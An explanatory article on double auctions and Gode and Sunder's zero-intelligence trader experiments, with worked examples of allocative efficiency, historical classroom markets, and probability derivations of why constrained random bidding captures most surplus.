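# Zero-intelligence trader experiments and whether market efficiency comes from the rules

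## How does a double auction work, and when is it efficient?

A zero-intelligence trader is a computer program that buys or sells in a simulated market by naming prices at random. The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder introduced these programs in 1993 to replace the human traders usually used in laboratory markets. They wanted to know how much of a market's success comes from traders' desire for profit and ability to learn, and how much comes from the trading rules. When they stopped the programs from trading at a loss, the market realised almost all the possible gains from trade. Economists still disagree about what that result means, and most of the disagreement concerns one kind of market, the double auction, and one measure of success, allocative efficiency.

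In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. In more familiar auctions, such as those for paintings, only the bidders name prices. A double auction is continuous if anyone may post at any time. The New York Stock Exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange run variants of the double auction (Niu and Parsons, 2018, *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*).

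### Values, costs and surplus

We can judge how well a market has done only if we know what the goods were worth to the traders, and on a real exchange nobody knows that. Experimenters therefore invent a good and assign its worth. They privately give each buyer a value and each seller a cost. A buyer earns her value minus the price she pays, and a seller earns the price minus her cost. Economists call these numbers induced values and costs because the promised profit gives traders a reason to treat an arbitrary number as what the unit is worth to them.

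Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, uses a small example market that the economist Robert Sugden suggested to her. Five buyers each want one unit and value it at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers each have one unit to sell, at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1.

The values, ordered from highest to lowest, form a descending staircase with one unit to a step. This is the demand curve, which shows how many units buyers would take at each price. The costs, ordered from lowest to highest, form a rising staircase, the supply curve. At a price of 4.50, three buyers would gain by buying (those at 10, 8 and 6), but only two sellers would gain by selling. At 6.50, there are three willing sellers and two willing buyers. The numbers match only between 5 and 6, where there are three of each. That price range and the quantity of three units are the competitive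 equilibrium.

When the buyer at 10 gets a unit from the seller at 1, they gain 9 in total. The price determines how they split the 9, but not its size. Surplus is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, added up over all the units traded. The largest surplus possible in the example market is 9 + 5 + 1 = 15, from the buyers at 10, 8 and 6 and the sellers at 1, 3 and 5. The total is the same however these six are paired, because their values always sum to 24 and their costs to 9. A fourth unit would at best go from the seller at 7 to the buyer at 4, reducing the total by 3. The six who trade in the best allocation are called intramarginal traders, and the other four are extramarginal.

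Allocative efficiency is the surplus that the traders realise as a percentage of the largest possible surplus:

efficiency = 100 × (sum of value minus cost over the units traded) ÷ (largest such sum available)

Niu and Parsons instead compute the ratio from individual profits, adding up the absolute difference between each trader's price and private value. This method works as long as nobody trades at a loss, because it counts losses as gains. The version with values and costs is therefore safer when traders may bid anything.

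Here is how some possible outcomes of the example market score:

| Who trades | Units | Surplus | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers 10, 8, 6 with sellers 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 15 | 100% |
| Buyers 10, 8 with sellers 1, 3 | 2 | 14 | 93% |
| Buyers 10, 8, 4 with sellers 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 13 | 87% |
| 10 with 7, 8 with 5, 6 with 3, 4 with 1 | 4 | 12 | 80% |
| 10 with 9, 8 with 7, 6 with 5, 4 with 3, 2 with 1 | 5 | 5 | 33% |

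In the last row, which is Tubaro's, everybody trades, every pair gains 1 and nobody loses, but the trades capture only a third of the possible surplus. So neither voluntary trade nor a high volume of trade guarantees efficiency.

The measure is also narrower than the word "efficiency" suggests, because a market can be fully efficient even if its prices vary widely and most people would consider the split of profits unfair. If the three intramarginal sellers each sold at cost, the buyers would get all 15, and the market would score 100%. It would score the same if the sellers got everything, or if one unit sold for 2 and the next for 9.

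### From the first bid to a trade

Nobody in the example market can see all ten numbers, so the traders have to find the right six people by shouting prices. Say the buyer at 8 opens with a bid of 2, and the seller at 5 asks for 9. The buyer at 10 bids 4. The seller at 3 asks for 7, and the seller at 1 undercuts that with 6. The best bid is now 4 and the best ask is 6, so there is no trade yet. Then the buyer at 10 raises her bid to 6, which matches the best ask, and the trade happens at that price. She earns 4 and the seller earns 5.

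If the buyer had bid 6.50, she would still have paid 6, because the order already standing sets the price. Under this rule, which Gjerstad and Shachat set out in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, an incoming bid trades at the ask it reaches, and an incoming ask trades at the bid it reaches. The buyer and seller then drop out, and the other eight traders continue until no bid reaches any ask. Bids typically start low and asks high, and the gap narrows as buyers compete with other buyers and sellers with other sellers. Some versions also require every new bid to beat the standing one.

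A continuous auction can allow inefficient trades that a slower procedure would avoid. Niu and Parsons contrast it with the clearing house, in which an auctioneer collects all the bids and asks, then picks one price at which the quantities match. In a clearing house, nobody trades unless everyone with a better offer trades too. In a continuous auction, a lot depends on who acts first. Suppose the buyer at 4 bids 3.50 early on, and the seller at 1 accepts. Both profit, but the cheapest unit has gone to a buyer who would get nothing in an efficient allocation. Once the buyers at 10 and 8 have taken the units that cost 3 and 5, the buyer at 6 has no seller she can afford, which is the outcome in the 87% row of the table.

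Price priority, the rule that the highest bid and the lowest ask come first, gives some protection. Any of the three intramarginal buyers can outbid a bid of 3.50 and still profit, and the buyer whose value is 4 can't bid above 4. But they must outbid it before a seller accepts it.

### Chamberlin's haggling students

Edward Chamberlin of Harvard, the first economist to build a market out of private values and costs, published his classroom experiments in 1948. According to *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993), Chamberlin hypothesized that markets would often miss the competitive equilibrium when each deal is final as soon as two people strike it. He gave students cards with their values or costs and let them walk around the room. A buyer and a seller would meet, haggle, and either agree or move on. When they agreed, Chamberlin wrote the price on the blackboard.

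Chamberlin ran 46 such markets. The students traded more than the equilibrium quantity in 42 and exactly that quantity in the other four. The average price was below the equilibrium in 39 markets and above it in the other seven. Prices varied widely from one pair to the next, and Gjerstad and Shachat write that the traders realized only a fraction of the available surplus. Chamberlin concluded that economists had assumed, without saying so, that the buyers and sellers in their models know the equilibrium, which only the economist knows.

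Making too many trades is the same failure as in the bottom rows of the table. Bergstrom (2004), in *Experimental Markets and Chamberlin's Excess Trading Conjecture*, proved that if traders keep going until no profitable pair is left, they must trade at least the equilibrium quantity. In the example market, after only two trades, at least one of the buyers at 10, 8 and 6 still has no unit, and at least one of the sellers at 1, 3 and 5 still has one. Any such buyer can trade profitably with any such seller, so trading continues. But traders can also exceed the equilibrium quantity. If a buyer at 10 meets the seller at 7 first, they can both profit from a trade, which leaves a cheaper seller free to trade with someone who values the unit at 4.

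Overshooting can also easily happen by chance. Bergstrom works through a market with 24 buyers and 24 sellers in which the equilibrium quantity is 16. If they pair off at random and every pair that can profit from a trade makes one, the probability of more than 16 trades is above 98%.

Chamberlin's counting slightly strengthened the pattern of excess trading. In four or five of the markets, he found one profitable trade left unmade at the end and counted it as made, reasoning that the pair would have met with more time. Bergstrom says this is probably why Chamberlin never saw too few trades. In data from 31 later classrooms, Bergstrom and Eugene Kwok again often found excess trading, but more than a third of the sessions with experienced traders matched the predicted number of trades, and a few fell short.

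The low prices are harder to explain. Berczi (1979) reports in *Chamberlin's Experimental Markets Revisited* that Chamberlin was surprised by both the low prices and the extra trades but could explain only the trades.

### Smith's public auction

Vernon Smith had taken part in Chamberlin's exercise as a Harvard graduate student, when the students thought it rather silly. Lying awake one night in 1955, he decided that running an experiment was a good idea but that Chamberlin had chosen the wrong market. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) reprints Smith's argument that if you want to show that equilibrium is out of reach, you should pick a procedure that favours it, because then a failure would be informative. So Smith borrowed the double auction from the stock and commodity exchanges. He also ran it over several trading "days", renewing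 everyone's value or cost each day.

Smith (1962) reported the results in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*. He kept Chamberlin's private cards and told participants not to trade at a loss. Anyone could raise a hand and call out a price to the whole room, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The two then sat out the rest of the period, which lasted five to ten minutes. In the first test, the cards ran from $0.75 to $3.25, with an equilibrium at $2.00 and six units. Over five periods, the students traded five, five, five, seven and six units, at prices between $1.70 and $2.25. Smith counted the extramarginal traders who made a trade rather than calculating efficiency as a percentage. In this test, there was one on each side in the fourth period, when the students traded seven units, and none in the other periods.

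Prices also moved quickly towards the equilibrium in most of the other tests, which used groups of a few dozen people who didn't know what was on each other's cards. Smith was so surprised that he thought the first result was an accident and looked for another class to test.

### Who deserves the credit?

Chamberlin's students and Smith's were much the same sort of people, but Smith changed two things at once. His traders heard every bid and ask, and they also had several rounds in which to learn, so the trading procedure alone may not explain the difference in results. Smith gave weight to both changes. In his summary he stresses the publicity of bids, offers and trades, along with the absence of collusion. In a footnote on Chamberlin he emphasizes experience instead: "It is only through some learning mechanism of this kind" that he could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium.

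Smith's variations don't settle the question either. In one test he let only sellers call out prices, and of all ten markets, this one most clearly failed to converge. When he let buyers call out prices too, trades moved towards the equilibrium at once. This suggests that the rules matter, but he tried it with only one group, and Bergstrom reports that in Smith's 1964 follow-up, the one-sided markets shifted prices somewhat but were just as efficient.

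Other tests suggest that the traders also matter. A graduate class in economic theory produced the most tightly clustered prices of any group under the ordinary rules. When Smith gave every seller the same cost of $3.10, prices stayed about 20 cents above it. He repeated that design with real money, including five cents for each completed trade, and by the third period every unit sold at exactly $3.10. The auction rules were the same, but the sellers cared more about making a sale.

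All of these traders could learn, and all of them were at least trying to make a profit. Comparing one procedure with another therefore can't show how much a procedure would achieve with traders who did neither.

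## What did Gode and Sunder's random traders do?

Gode and Sunder's random traders, which neither learn nor seek profit, grew out of Sunder's interest in program trading, in which computers buy and sell shares automatically. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, traces the idea to the stock market crash of 1987, which the press and most investigators blamed on program trading. Sunder doubted this because he thought programs imitating human intelligence should get much the same results as people, only faster. He started a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, and he and Gode adapted his market software so that both people and programs could trade in it.

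In 1989, twelve people, mostly MBA students from the course, traded by keyboard. Supply and demand crossed at a price between $82 and $86. The traders didn't know this, but their prices soon settled in the low $80s. Sunder then asked each student to write a program to trade in the same market. The programs had little in common with each other or with how the students had traded by hand. The programs' prices started near $100, the middle of the permitted range, and soon moved to the equilibrium, but stayed rather volatile.

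Sunder's students wanted to compete against a program written by him, so he and Gode wrote one. It was a single line of code that named random prices, excluding any that could cause a loss. They filled a market with twelve copies of it. Prices varied more than in the other two markets but still came close to the equilibrium, and the copies realised about 99% of the possible surplus, virtually the same as the students.

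Sunder and Gode were convinced that the software was faulty. They spent months looking for errors and found many, but none that changed the result. When they presented it at a conference at the University of Arizona, they heard the objection that the result might be an accident of the values and costs they had chosen, so they ran more simulations. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared people and programs under five sets of values and costs.

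### The market

Each market had six buyers and six sellers, either all human or all programs of one kind. The human traders were graduate business students. A trader could deal in several units, each with its own private value or cost. For example, the 1989 screen that Sunder reproduces shows a seller with up to six units to sell. The first costs her $34 and the second $46, but she pays for a unit only if she sells it.

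Traders had to buy or sell their units in order, starting with the most profitable. That seller had to sell the $34 unit before she could offer the $46 one, and buyers had to start with the unit they valued most.

Prices were whole numbers from 1 to 200, according to Ladley's *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012). A trading period lasted four minutes for the students and 30 seconds for the programs. As in Smith's experiments, the traders kept the same values and costs for several periods.

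Gode and Sunder simplified the double auction in three ways. Every bid or ask was for one unit. The standing order set the price, as in the example market. Each trade cancelled all the other bids and asks, so the remaining traders had to submit new ones.

LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008) rebuilt the simulation in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* and found that its high efficiency depends on the last of these simplifications, which gives traders fresh chances to name a price. They also reconstructed some rules that Gode and Sunder hadn't spelled out in the 1993 paper. Buyers couldn't resell what they had bought. The software put the traders in a random queue and asked each in turn for a price. After a trade, those whose orders it had cancelled went to the back of the queue. If the whole queue had a turn without a trade, the software cleared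 the orders and began a new queue.

### The two kinds of random trader

The unconstrained zero-intelligence trader, or ZI-U, follows this rule whenever its turn comes:

1. Draw a whole number from 1 to 200, with every number equally likely.
2. Post it as a bid if you are a buyer, or as an ask if you are a seller.

The constrained trader, ZI-C, has one extra step:

1. Look up the value or cost of the next unit you may trade.
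2. If you are a buyer, draw a whole number from 1 to that value. If you are a seller, draw one from that cost to 200. Every number in the range is equally likely.
3. Post it as a bid or an ask.

The market software made a new bid the standing bid if it was higher than the previous one, and executed a trade if the bid reached the standing ask. It handled asks the same way, with lower asks replacing higher ones. So the trading programs never had to decide whether to accept an offer or when to act.

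Suppose the seller with the $34 unit is a program, and the standing bid is $80. As a ZI-C trader, it draws a price from $34 to $200 and has a 28% chance of drawing $80 or less. If it does, it sells at $80 and earns $46, and it then draws from $46 to $200 for its next unit. As a ZI-U trader, it has a 40% chance of selling, but it can also sell at a loss. If the standing bid were $20 and it drew $15, it would sell at $20 and lose $14.

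LiCalzi and colleagues quote the original definition of a zero-intelligence trader, which "does not seek or maximize profits, and does not observe, remember or learn". The definition covers both ZI-C and ZI-U traders. A ZI-C seller with a cost of 34 is as likely to ask for 40 as for 140, even if the last ten units all sold for more than 100. It avoids losses but does not try to increase its profit, and it trades no better in the sixth period than in the first.

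The idea of choosing at random within limits came from the economist Gary Becker, who showed in 1962 that consumers who choose at random within their budgets still buy less of a good when its price rises. Sunder describes the 1993 experiment as combining Becker's random choice with Smith's auction. Gode and Sunder likewise call their ban on losing trades a budget constraint, but critics dispute that name, so "no-loss constraint" is safer.

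### How efficient were they?

Niu and Parsons reprint the mean allocative efficiency of each group, in percent:

| Market | ZI-U traders | ZI-C traders | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The ZI-C traders scored higher than the students in three of the five markets. In Markets 1 and 2 the difference is too small to mean much, but in Market 5 it is almost seven points. The averages don't show whether the students in Market 5 missed good trades or made bad ones.

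Gode and Sunder wanted to know how much of the efficiency gap between the ZI-U traders and the students was due to human intelligence and the desire for profit. The ZI-C traders avoid losses but have none of the students' other abilities, so comparing them with the other two groups shows how much of the gap the no-loss constraint explains. In Market 4 the students' efficiency was 50.3 points higher than the ZI-U traders', and the constraint alone accounted for 49.4 of those points. In Market 3 it accounted for 22.3 of 23.3 points. In the other three markets, the ZI-C traders were more efficient than the students. Average efficiency across the five markets was 78% for the ZI-U traders, 99% for the ZI-C traders and 98% for the students.

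### Why did the unconstrained traders sometimes do well?

Traders who ignore their own values and costs can still reach 90% efficiency, partly because efficiency doesn't depend on how a buyer and seller split the gain from a trade, even when one of them makes a loss. If a buyer with a value of 100 pays 180 to a seller with a cost of 40, she loses 80 and he gains 140, so the trade adds 60 to the surplus. A trade reduces the surplus only if the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's value.

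ZI-U traders make plenty of those trades too. A random bid will match or exceed a random ask from the same range about half the time, whatever the units are worth. LiCalzi and colleagues point out that, because computers are fast, each trader probably got several turns in 30 seconds. So the ZI-U traders may well have traded nearly every unit they could, including those that should have stayed with their sellers.

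Suppose they did trade everything, and that buyers and sellers had the same number of units. The surplus is then the sum of all the values minus the sum of all the costs, however the units are paired. If S is the largest possible surplus, and L is the amount by which the costs of the extramarginal units exceed their values, then

ZI-U efficiency = 100 × (S − L) ÷ S

In the example market from the previous section, with buyers at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and sellers at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, S is 15. L is (7 + 9) − (4 + 2) = 10, so the efficiency is 33%. We can change the four extramarginal values and costs without affecting the equilibrium quantity or the largest possible surplus. If the two weakest buyers value the good at 5 and the two weakest sellers have costs of 6, L is only 2, and the efficiency rises to 87%. If those buyers instead have values of 1 and 2 and those sellers have costs of 12 and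 14, L is 23 and the efficiency is −53%, so the traders as a group would have been better off not trading.

Sunder makes the same point about allocating goods by decree. Efficiency can be arbitrarily low, and even negative, depending on the extramarginal values and costs.

If the ZI-U traders did trade everything, the formula and their scores imply that L was about a tenth of S in Markets 1 and 2 and about half of S in Market 4. Their scores would then mostly reflect the values and costs that Gode and Sunder assigned, and a score of 90% would not be evidence of clever traders or a clever auction. The no-loss constraint would have looked most valuable in Market 4 because indiscriminate trading did the most damage there.

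The constraint prevents that damage because when a seller's cost is above a buyer's value, any price causes at least one of them a loss. But it doesn't guarantee efficiency. In the example market, everyone can profit and the score can still be 33%. The ZI-C traders scored far above that, and the reason has to do with which bids and asks the double auction matches first.

### Who got the profits?

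The students and the ZI-C traders differed more in how they divided the surplus. The measure for this is profit dispersion, which compares each trader's actual profit, *a*, with the profit *π* that the same trader would earn at the competitive equilibrium. For *n* traders,

profit dispersion = √( Σ(*a* − *π*)² ÷ *n* )

Profit dispersion is zero if all traders earn exactly their equilibrium profit. Because the differences from equilibrium profit are squared, a few very lucky or unlucky traders raise it a lot.

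In the example market, the equilibrium price is 5.50. If the buyers at 10, 8 and 6 buy from the sellers at 1, 3 and 5 respectively, all at 5.50, efficiency is 100% and profit dispersion is zero. Now suppose the buyer at 10 pays 2 to the seller at 1, the buyer at 8 pays 7 to the seller at 3, and the last pair still trades at 5.50. The surplus is still 15, so efficiency is still 100%. But the first buyer earns 3.50 more than at the equilibrium price and her seller 3.50 less, while the second buyer earns 1.50 less and her seller 1.50 more. Profit dispersion over all ten traders is now 1.70.

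In the 1993 markets, profit dispersion was by far the highest among the ZI-U traders, who often paid far too much or sold for far too little. It was lower among the ZI-C traders but still higher than among the students, according to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021). Ladley adds that the students' profit dispersion tended to fall slightly from one period to the next, while neither kind of program showed such a trend. Since the programs and the students used the same auction, the auction alone can't explain the students' improvement, which Gode and Sunder attributed to memory or strategy.

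In this experiment, intelligence affected the traders' individual profits rather than their total profit. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), Gode and Sunder proposed profit dispersion as a better marker of traders' intelligence than allocative efficiency.

When random bidding already achieves at least 97% of the possible surplus, clever traders can raise the total by at most three percentage points, but they can still gain a lot at one another's expense.

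### What did Gode and Sunder conclude?

ZI-U prices fluctuated without any pattern, while the students' prices settled near the equilibrium after some early adjustment. ZI-C prices were more volatile than the students' and did not improve from one period to the next, but within each period they tended to move towards the equilibrium. Tubaro reports that Gode and Sunder's regressions showed the typical distance from the equilibrium price shrinking as more units were traded. They called this convergence, though that description is disputed, and credited it to "market discipline", by which they meant the market's rule against trading at a loss.

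Gode and Sunder made a modest claim about efficiency and a much stronger one. The modest claim is that traders' motives and abilities add little to the efficiency of this kind of auction. Tubaro quotes their estimate that the effect is of "a second-order magnitude at best", and Gjerstad and Shachat quote a similar statement that "learning, intelligence, or profit motivation is not necessary".

The table supports this well for the five markets. Programs without any of those qualities did about as well as the students, whose largest lead was a single point. But the qualities could be unnecessary and still have contributed to the students' results. The students may have reached 99% by looking for profit and learning from prices, even though random bidding would also have got them there. Their intelligence may also have both helped and hurt, for instance if some missed a trade by holding out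 for a better price while others spotted bargains that a random bidder would have missed. The experiment compares only the totals, so we can't tell from it whether either of these happened.

Gode and Sunder make the strong claim that the efficiency of a double auction "derives largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation ...". They add that Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that markets turn self-interest into a public benefit, may be more powerful than some people thought, because it can produce rational overall results even when individuals are irrational.

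The ZI-U and ZI-C traders used the same auction and differed only in that ZI-C traders could not trade at a loss, so the 20-point gap between their average scores measures the effect of that constraint. The gap is evidence for the importance of the market's structure only if the constraint is part of that structure. Gode and Sunder thought it was, because a market can't let people make deals they can't settle, but Gjerstad and Shachat regard it as a fact about the traders.

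Gode and Sunder also used the same auction procedure for all their traders, whereas Chamberlin and Smith had used similar people under different procedures. Their results therefore don't show how ZI-C traders would have scored if they had moved around a room and bargained in pairs, as Chamberlin's students did, or if old bids and asks had stayed in place after each trade.

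## Why do random bids lead to nearly efficient trades?

In the example market, buyers value the good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers have costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If each buyer trades with the seller whose cost is one below the buyer's value, all five trades are profitable, but two thirds of the possible surplus is lost. ZI-C traders rarely match this badly, partly because buyers with higher values tend to bid more and sellers with lower costs tend to ask less, even when they choose prices at random, and partly because the double auction fills the best bids and asks first.

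### Three ways to lose surplus

In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (1997), Gode and Sunder traced the efficiency of double auctions to rules that an outsider can observe. According to Sunder, they found three causes of lost surplus: traders make losing trades, they miss profitable ones, and extramarginal traders displace intramarginal ones.

Traders avoid losing trades when they can refuse an offer and know when to refuse it. The right to refuse doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know that she shouldn't pay more than the good is worth to her, so the 1997 analysis assumes that traders have both the right and the judgement. The no-loss constraint gives ZI-C traders both. Duffy (2006) points out in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* that this requires traders to know their values and costs exactly and remember which units they have already traded. People in auction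 experiments sometimes bid more than their own values.

Two traders can miss a profitable trade because the buyer bids less than the seller asks. If the buyer who values the good at 10 bids 3, and the seller whose cost is 1 asks for 8, they miss a gain of 9. They can still make the trade if the market lets them submit new prices.

Displacement is harder to notice, because everyone who trades makes a profit and no profitable trade remains at the end. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, give the example of one seller with a cost of $7 and two buyers who value the unit at $19 and $13. If the $13 buyer gets the unit, the surplus is $6 instead of the possible $12, so efficiency is 50%.

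Resale would undo the loss from displacement, since the buyer who values the unit at $13 could resell it to the buyer who values it at $19. Gode and Sunder rule this out in their models. Services and perishable goods are hard to resell, and resale is also limited by transaction costs and by buyers who can't judge what they are getting. With free resale and enough time, any market would also reach 100% efficiency, leaving nothing to explain. Without resale, a market can avoid losses from displacement only if the unit goes to the right buyer in the first trade.

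### When does a random bid reach a random ask?

Take one ZI-C buyer with value *v* and one ZI-C seller with cost *c*, where *c* is less than *v*. The buyer bids any price from 0 to *v* with equal probability. The seller asks any price from *c* up to a ceiling *M*, which is at least *v*. For simplicity, prices need not be whole numbers. The two trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask, and this requires three things:

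1. The bid must be above *c*, because the seller never asks for less. The probability is (*v* − *c*) ÷ *v*.
2. The ask must be below *v*, because the buyer never bids more. The probability is (*v* − *c*) ÷ (*M* − *c*).
3. Both prices now lie between *c* and *v*, with every position equally likely, so the bid is the higher of the two half the time.

Multiplying these gives

probability of crossing = (*v* − *c*)² ÷ (2*v*(*M* − *c*))

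The gain from trade, *v* − *c*, appears squared because a larger gain makes it more likely both that the bid exceeds the seller's cost and that the ask is below the buyer's value.

With a ceiling of 12, the pairs in the example market have these chances of crossing on a single try, in percent:

| | Cost 1 | Cost 3 | Cost 5 | Cost 7 | Cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 10 | 36.8 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
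| Value 8 | 27.8 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Value 6 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Value 4 | 10.2 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value 2 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The buyer who values the good at 10 and the seller whose cost is 1 would gain 9 between them, and their random bid and ask cross about 37% of the time. The same buyer and the seller whose cost is 9 would gain only 1, and their bid and ask cross less than 2% of the time. So the first trade is worth nine times as much as the second and is 22 times as likely.

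Suppose the traders met in random pairs, roughly as Chamberlin's students did, and each named one random price per meeting. Fifteen of the 25 possible pairs could trade without a loss. Nine of those fifteen, or 60%, consist of two intramarginal traders, but these nine would make 86% of the first trades. The five pairs in the bad arrangement at the start of this section would make only 4% of the first trades, and efficiency falls to 33% only if all five of those pairs trade.

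The buyer with a value of 10 bids 5 on average, while the buyer with a value of 4 bids 2, only because the first draws its bids from a wider range.

The ceiling of 12 is arbitrary. At 200, the highest price allowed in the 1993 experiments, even the best pair would cross only 2% of the time, because most asks would be far too high. But a higher ceiling mostly slows trading. In their 2003 simulations, Gode and Sunder found that raising it increased prices slightly and had a negligible effect on efficiency.

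### Serving the highest bid first

If the buyer who values a unit at 4 takes the one that costs 1, total surplus can reach at most 13 of the possible 15. How often an extramarginal buyer gets the cheapest unit depends on both the bidding and the trading rule.

Imagine that the seller at 1 is the only seller, and that everyone draws a new price after each failed attempt. The table shows how often the unit goes to the buyer at 4 or the buyer at 2:

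| | Buyers bid anything | Buyers never bid above their values |
|---|---|---|
| The seller meets one random buyer at a time | 40% | 13% |
| The seller meets the highest of the five bids | 40% | 1.4% |

When buyers ignore their values, all five are equally likely to get the unit, including the two who are extramarginal, meaning their values are below the equilibrium price. Giving priority to the highest bid doesn't make the unit more likely to go to a buyer who values it more, because the bids are unrelated to the buyers' values.

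Under the no-loss constraint, a bid provides some evidence of the buyer's value, though it is weak. A bid of 7 can come only from the buyer at 10 or the buyer at 8, while a bid of 1 could come from anyone. Even if the seller meets the buyers one at a time, those with low values reach its ask less often, and the share of bad trades falls to 13%. Price priority screens out low-value buyers much more effectively. The buyers at 4 and 2 make the highest of the five bids only about 3.5% of the time, and even then the bid is often below the ask, so they make just 1.4% of the trades.

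This makes it hard to tell how much of the efficiency comes from the constraint and how much from the auction. The constraint helps somewhat even without price priority, but price priority helps only if something ties bids to values. Tubaro likewise argues that random bidding within the no-loss limits favours the right traders but needs a suitable way of pairing them. The same reasoning applies to sellers, with the lowest ask in place of the highest bid.

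The example is kinder to price priority than a continuous auction would be, because it lets all five buyers bid before anyone trades.

### Getting another chance

Even with a 37% chance of crossing, a market that allowed only one attempt per pair would leave many profitable trades unmade. Repeated attempts soon make valuable trades likely. If the buyer at 10 and the seller at 1 draw new prices each time, they have a 96% chance of crossing at least once in seven tries.

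The buyer at 6 and the seller at 5 would gain only 1 together, and they need 84 tries on average to trade. If time runs out first, the market loses 1 out of a possible 15. Random traders are therefore most likely to miss the trades that would add the least to the total gain.

Trade becomes even more likely if old prices stand until someone beats them. Suppose a buyer with a value of 1 and a seller with a cost of 0 both draw prices at random between 0 and 1. In the first round, the bid is above the ask half the time. If old prices lapse after each round, the chance of a trade is 75% within two rounds and 87.5% within three. If the best bid and best ask stand, the chances are 83% and 95%. The pair then fails to trade within two rounds only if both bids are below both asks, which happens one time in six because the two bids must be the lowest of four random numbers.

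Sunder gives the same figure of 50% for the expected efficiency of a double auction that ends after the first round, and suggests that the chance to bid repeatedly may explain why double auctions outperform sealed-bid auctions, in which each buyer submits one secret bid. In their 2003 paper, Gode and Sunder say that, given enough time, ZI-C traders always complete every profitable trade, so all the inefficiency comes from displacement. Extra rounds don't reduce displacement in the same way, because they also give extramarginal traders more chances to trade.

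### Adding the rules one at a time

To find out how much each rule contributes, Gode and Sunder used a market simple enough to solve with algebra. One seller has a unit that costs 0, and one buyer values it at 1. Another *n* buyers, called extramarginal, each value it at β, a number between 0 and 1. The largest possible surplus is 1, and 1 − β of it is lost if an extramarginal buyer gets the unit. The expected loss is 1 − β multiplied by the probability that this happens, and only the probability depends on the rules.

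Without a market, the unit goes to a buyer chosen at random. With *n* extramarginal buyers, the probability of displacement, meaning that one of them gets the unit instead of the intramarginal buyer, is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). As *n* grows, this probability approaches 1, and efficiency approaches zero if the extramarginal buyers place almost no value on the unit.

**Binding bids and price priority.** Each buyer now submits one random bid between 0 and its value. The highest bidder gets the unit and has to honour the bid. The bid of the buyer at 1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability of falling below any given price in that range is equal to the price itself. The highest of *n* bids between 0 and β is, on average, β*n* ÷ (*n* + 1). This average is therefore also the probability of displacement, and

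expected loss = β(1 − β) × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

Price priority multiplies the probability of displacement by β, so it reduces that probability most for the buyers who would do the most damage. With a very large crowd, the expected loss is β(1 − β), the probability of displacement times the damage. This loss is greatest when β is one half, where it reaches 25%. Efficiency is then 75%, which matches the lower bound Sunder reports for these two rules.

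**Asks as well as bids.** In a double auction the seller also names a random price, here between 0 and 1. All the traders name their prices before the auction compares the highest bid with the lowest ask, and if there is no trade, they go another round. With a very large crowd, some extramarginal buyer bids almost exactly β in every round. Each round can then go one of three ways:

- The buyer at 1 bids more than β, with probability 1 − β. The crowd can't beat this bid, so if it stands until the seller's ask comes down to it, the right buyer gets the unit.
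- The buyer at 1 bids less than β and the seller asks for less than β, with probability β². The crowd gets the unit.
- The buyer at 1 bids less than β and the seller asks for more, with probability β(1 − β). Nobody trades, and the next round begins from the same position.

If *P* is the overall probability of displacement, then *P* = β² + β(1 − β)*P*, and so

*P* = β² ÷ (1 − β + β²)

expected loss = β²(1 − β) ÷ (1 − β + β²)

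The loss is greatest when β is about 0.64. It is then just over 19%, which agrees with the bound of 81% that Sunder gives for this kind of double auction. The table compares the two auctions when the crowd is very large:

| Value of extramarginal buyers (β) | Displacement, sealed bids | Efficiency, sealed bids | Displacement, double auction | Efficiency, double auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 91% | 1% | 99% |
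| 0.3 | 30% | 79% | 11% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.64 | 64% | 77% | 53% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 91% | 89% | 91% |

When β is 0.9, the wrong buyer nearly always gets the unit, but little value is lost because that buyer values it almost as much as the right one. When β is 0.1, a mistake would lose much more value, but the low-value buyers rarely outbid the right one. Gode and Sunder centred their 1997 explanation on this inverse relationship between the size of a loss and its probability. A clever bidder weighs the profit from a low bid against the risk that nobody accepts it. Random traders make no such calculation, but the market as a whole still has a similar trade-off.

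The double auction improves on sealed bids because sellers sometimes ask for far more than their cost. If a seller whose cost is 0 asks for 0.80, the many buyers who can bid at most 0.64 can't trade, which gives the buyer who values the good at 1 time to draw a higher bid. In the sealed-bid auction, the seller takes the best offer of the first round.

Each of these percentages is an average over many runs. With one unit for sale, a single run scores either 100% or β.

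Both calculations assume that the auction collects everyone's prices before it serves anyone. If a sealed-bid auction sold the unit to whoever bid first, the probability of displacement would return to *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), the same as with no market, because price priority needs several bids to choose from. According to Sunder, auctions that wait to collect bids are therefore more efficient than continuous ones but take longer to discover a price. Sunder adds that publishing bids and asks helps intramarginal traders outbid or undercut the others sooner. This is plausible for people, but a ZI-C trader observes nothing, so it can't respond to published prices.

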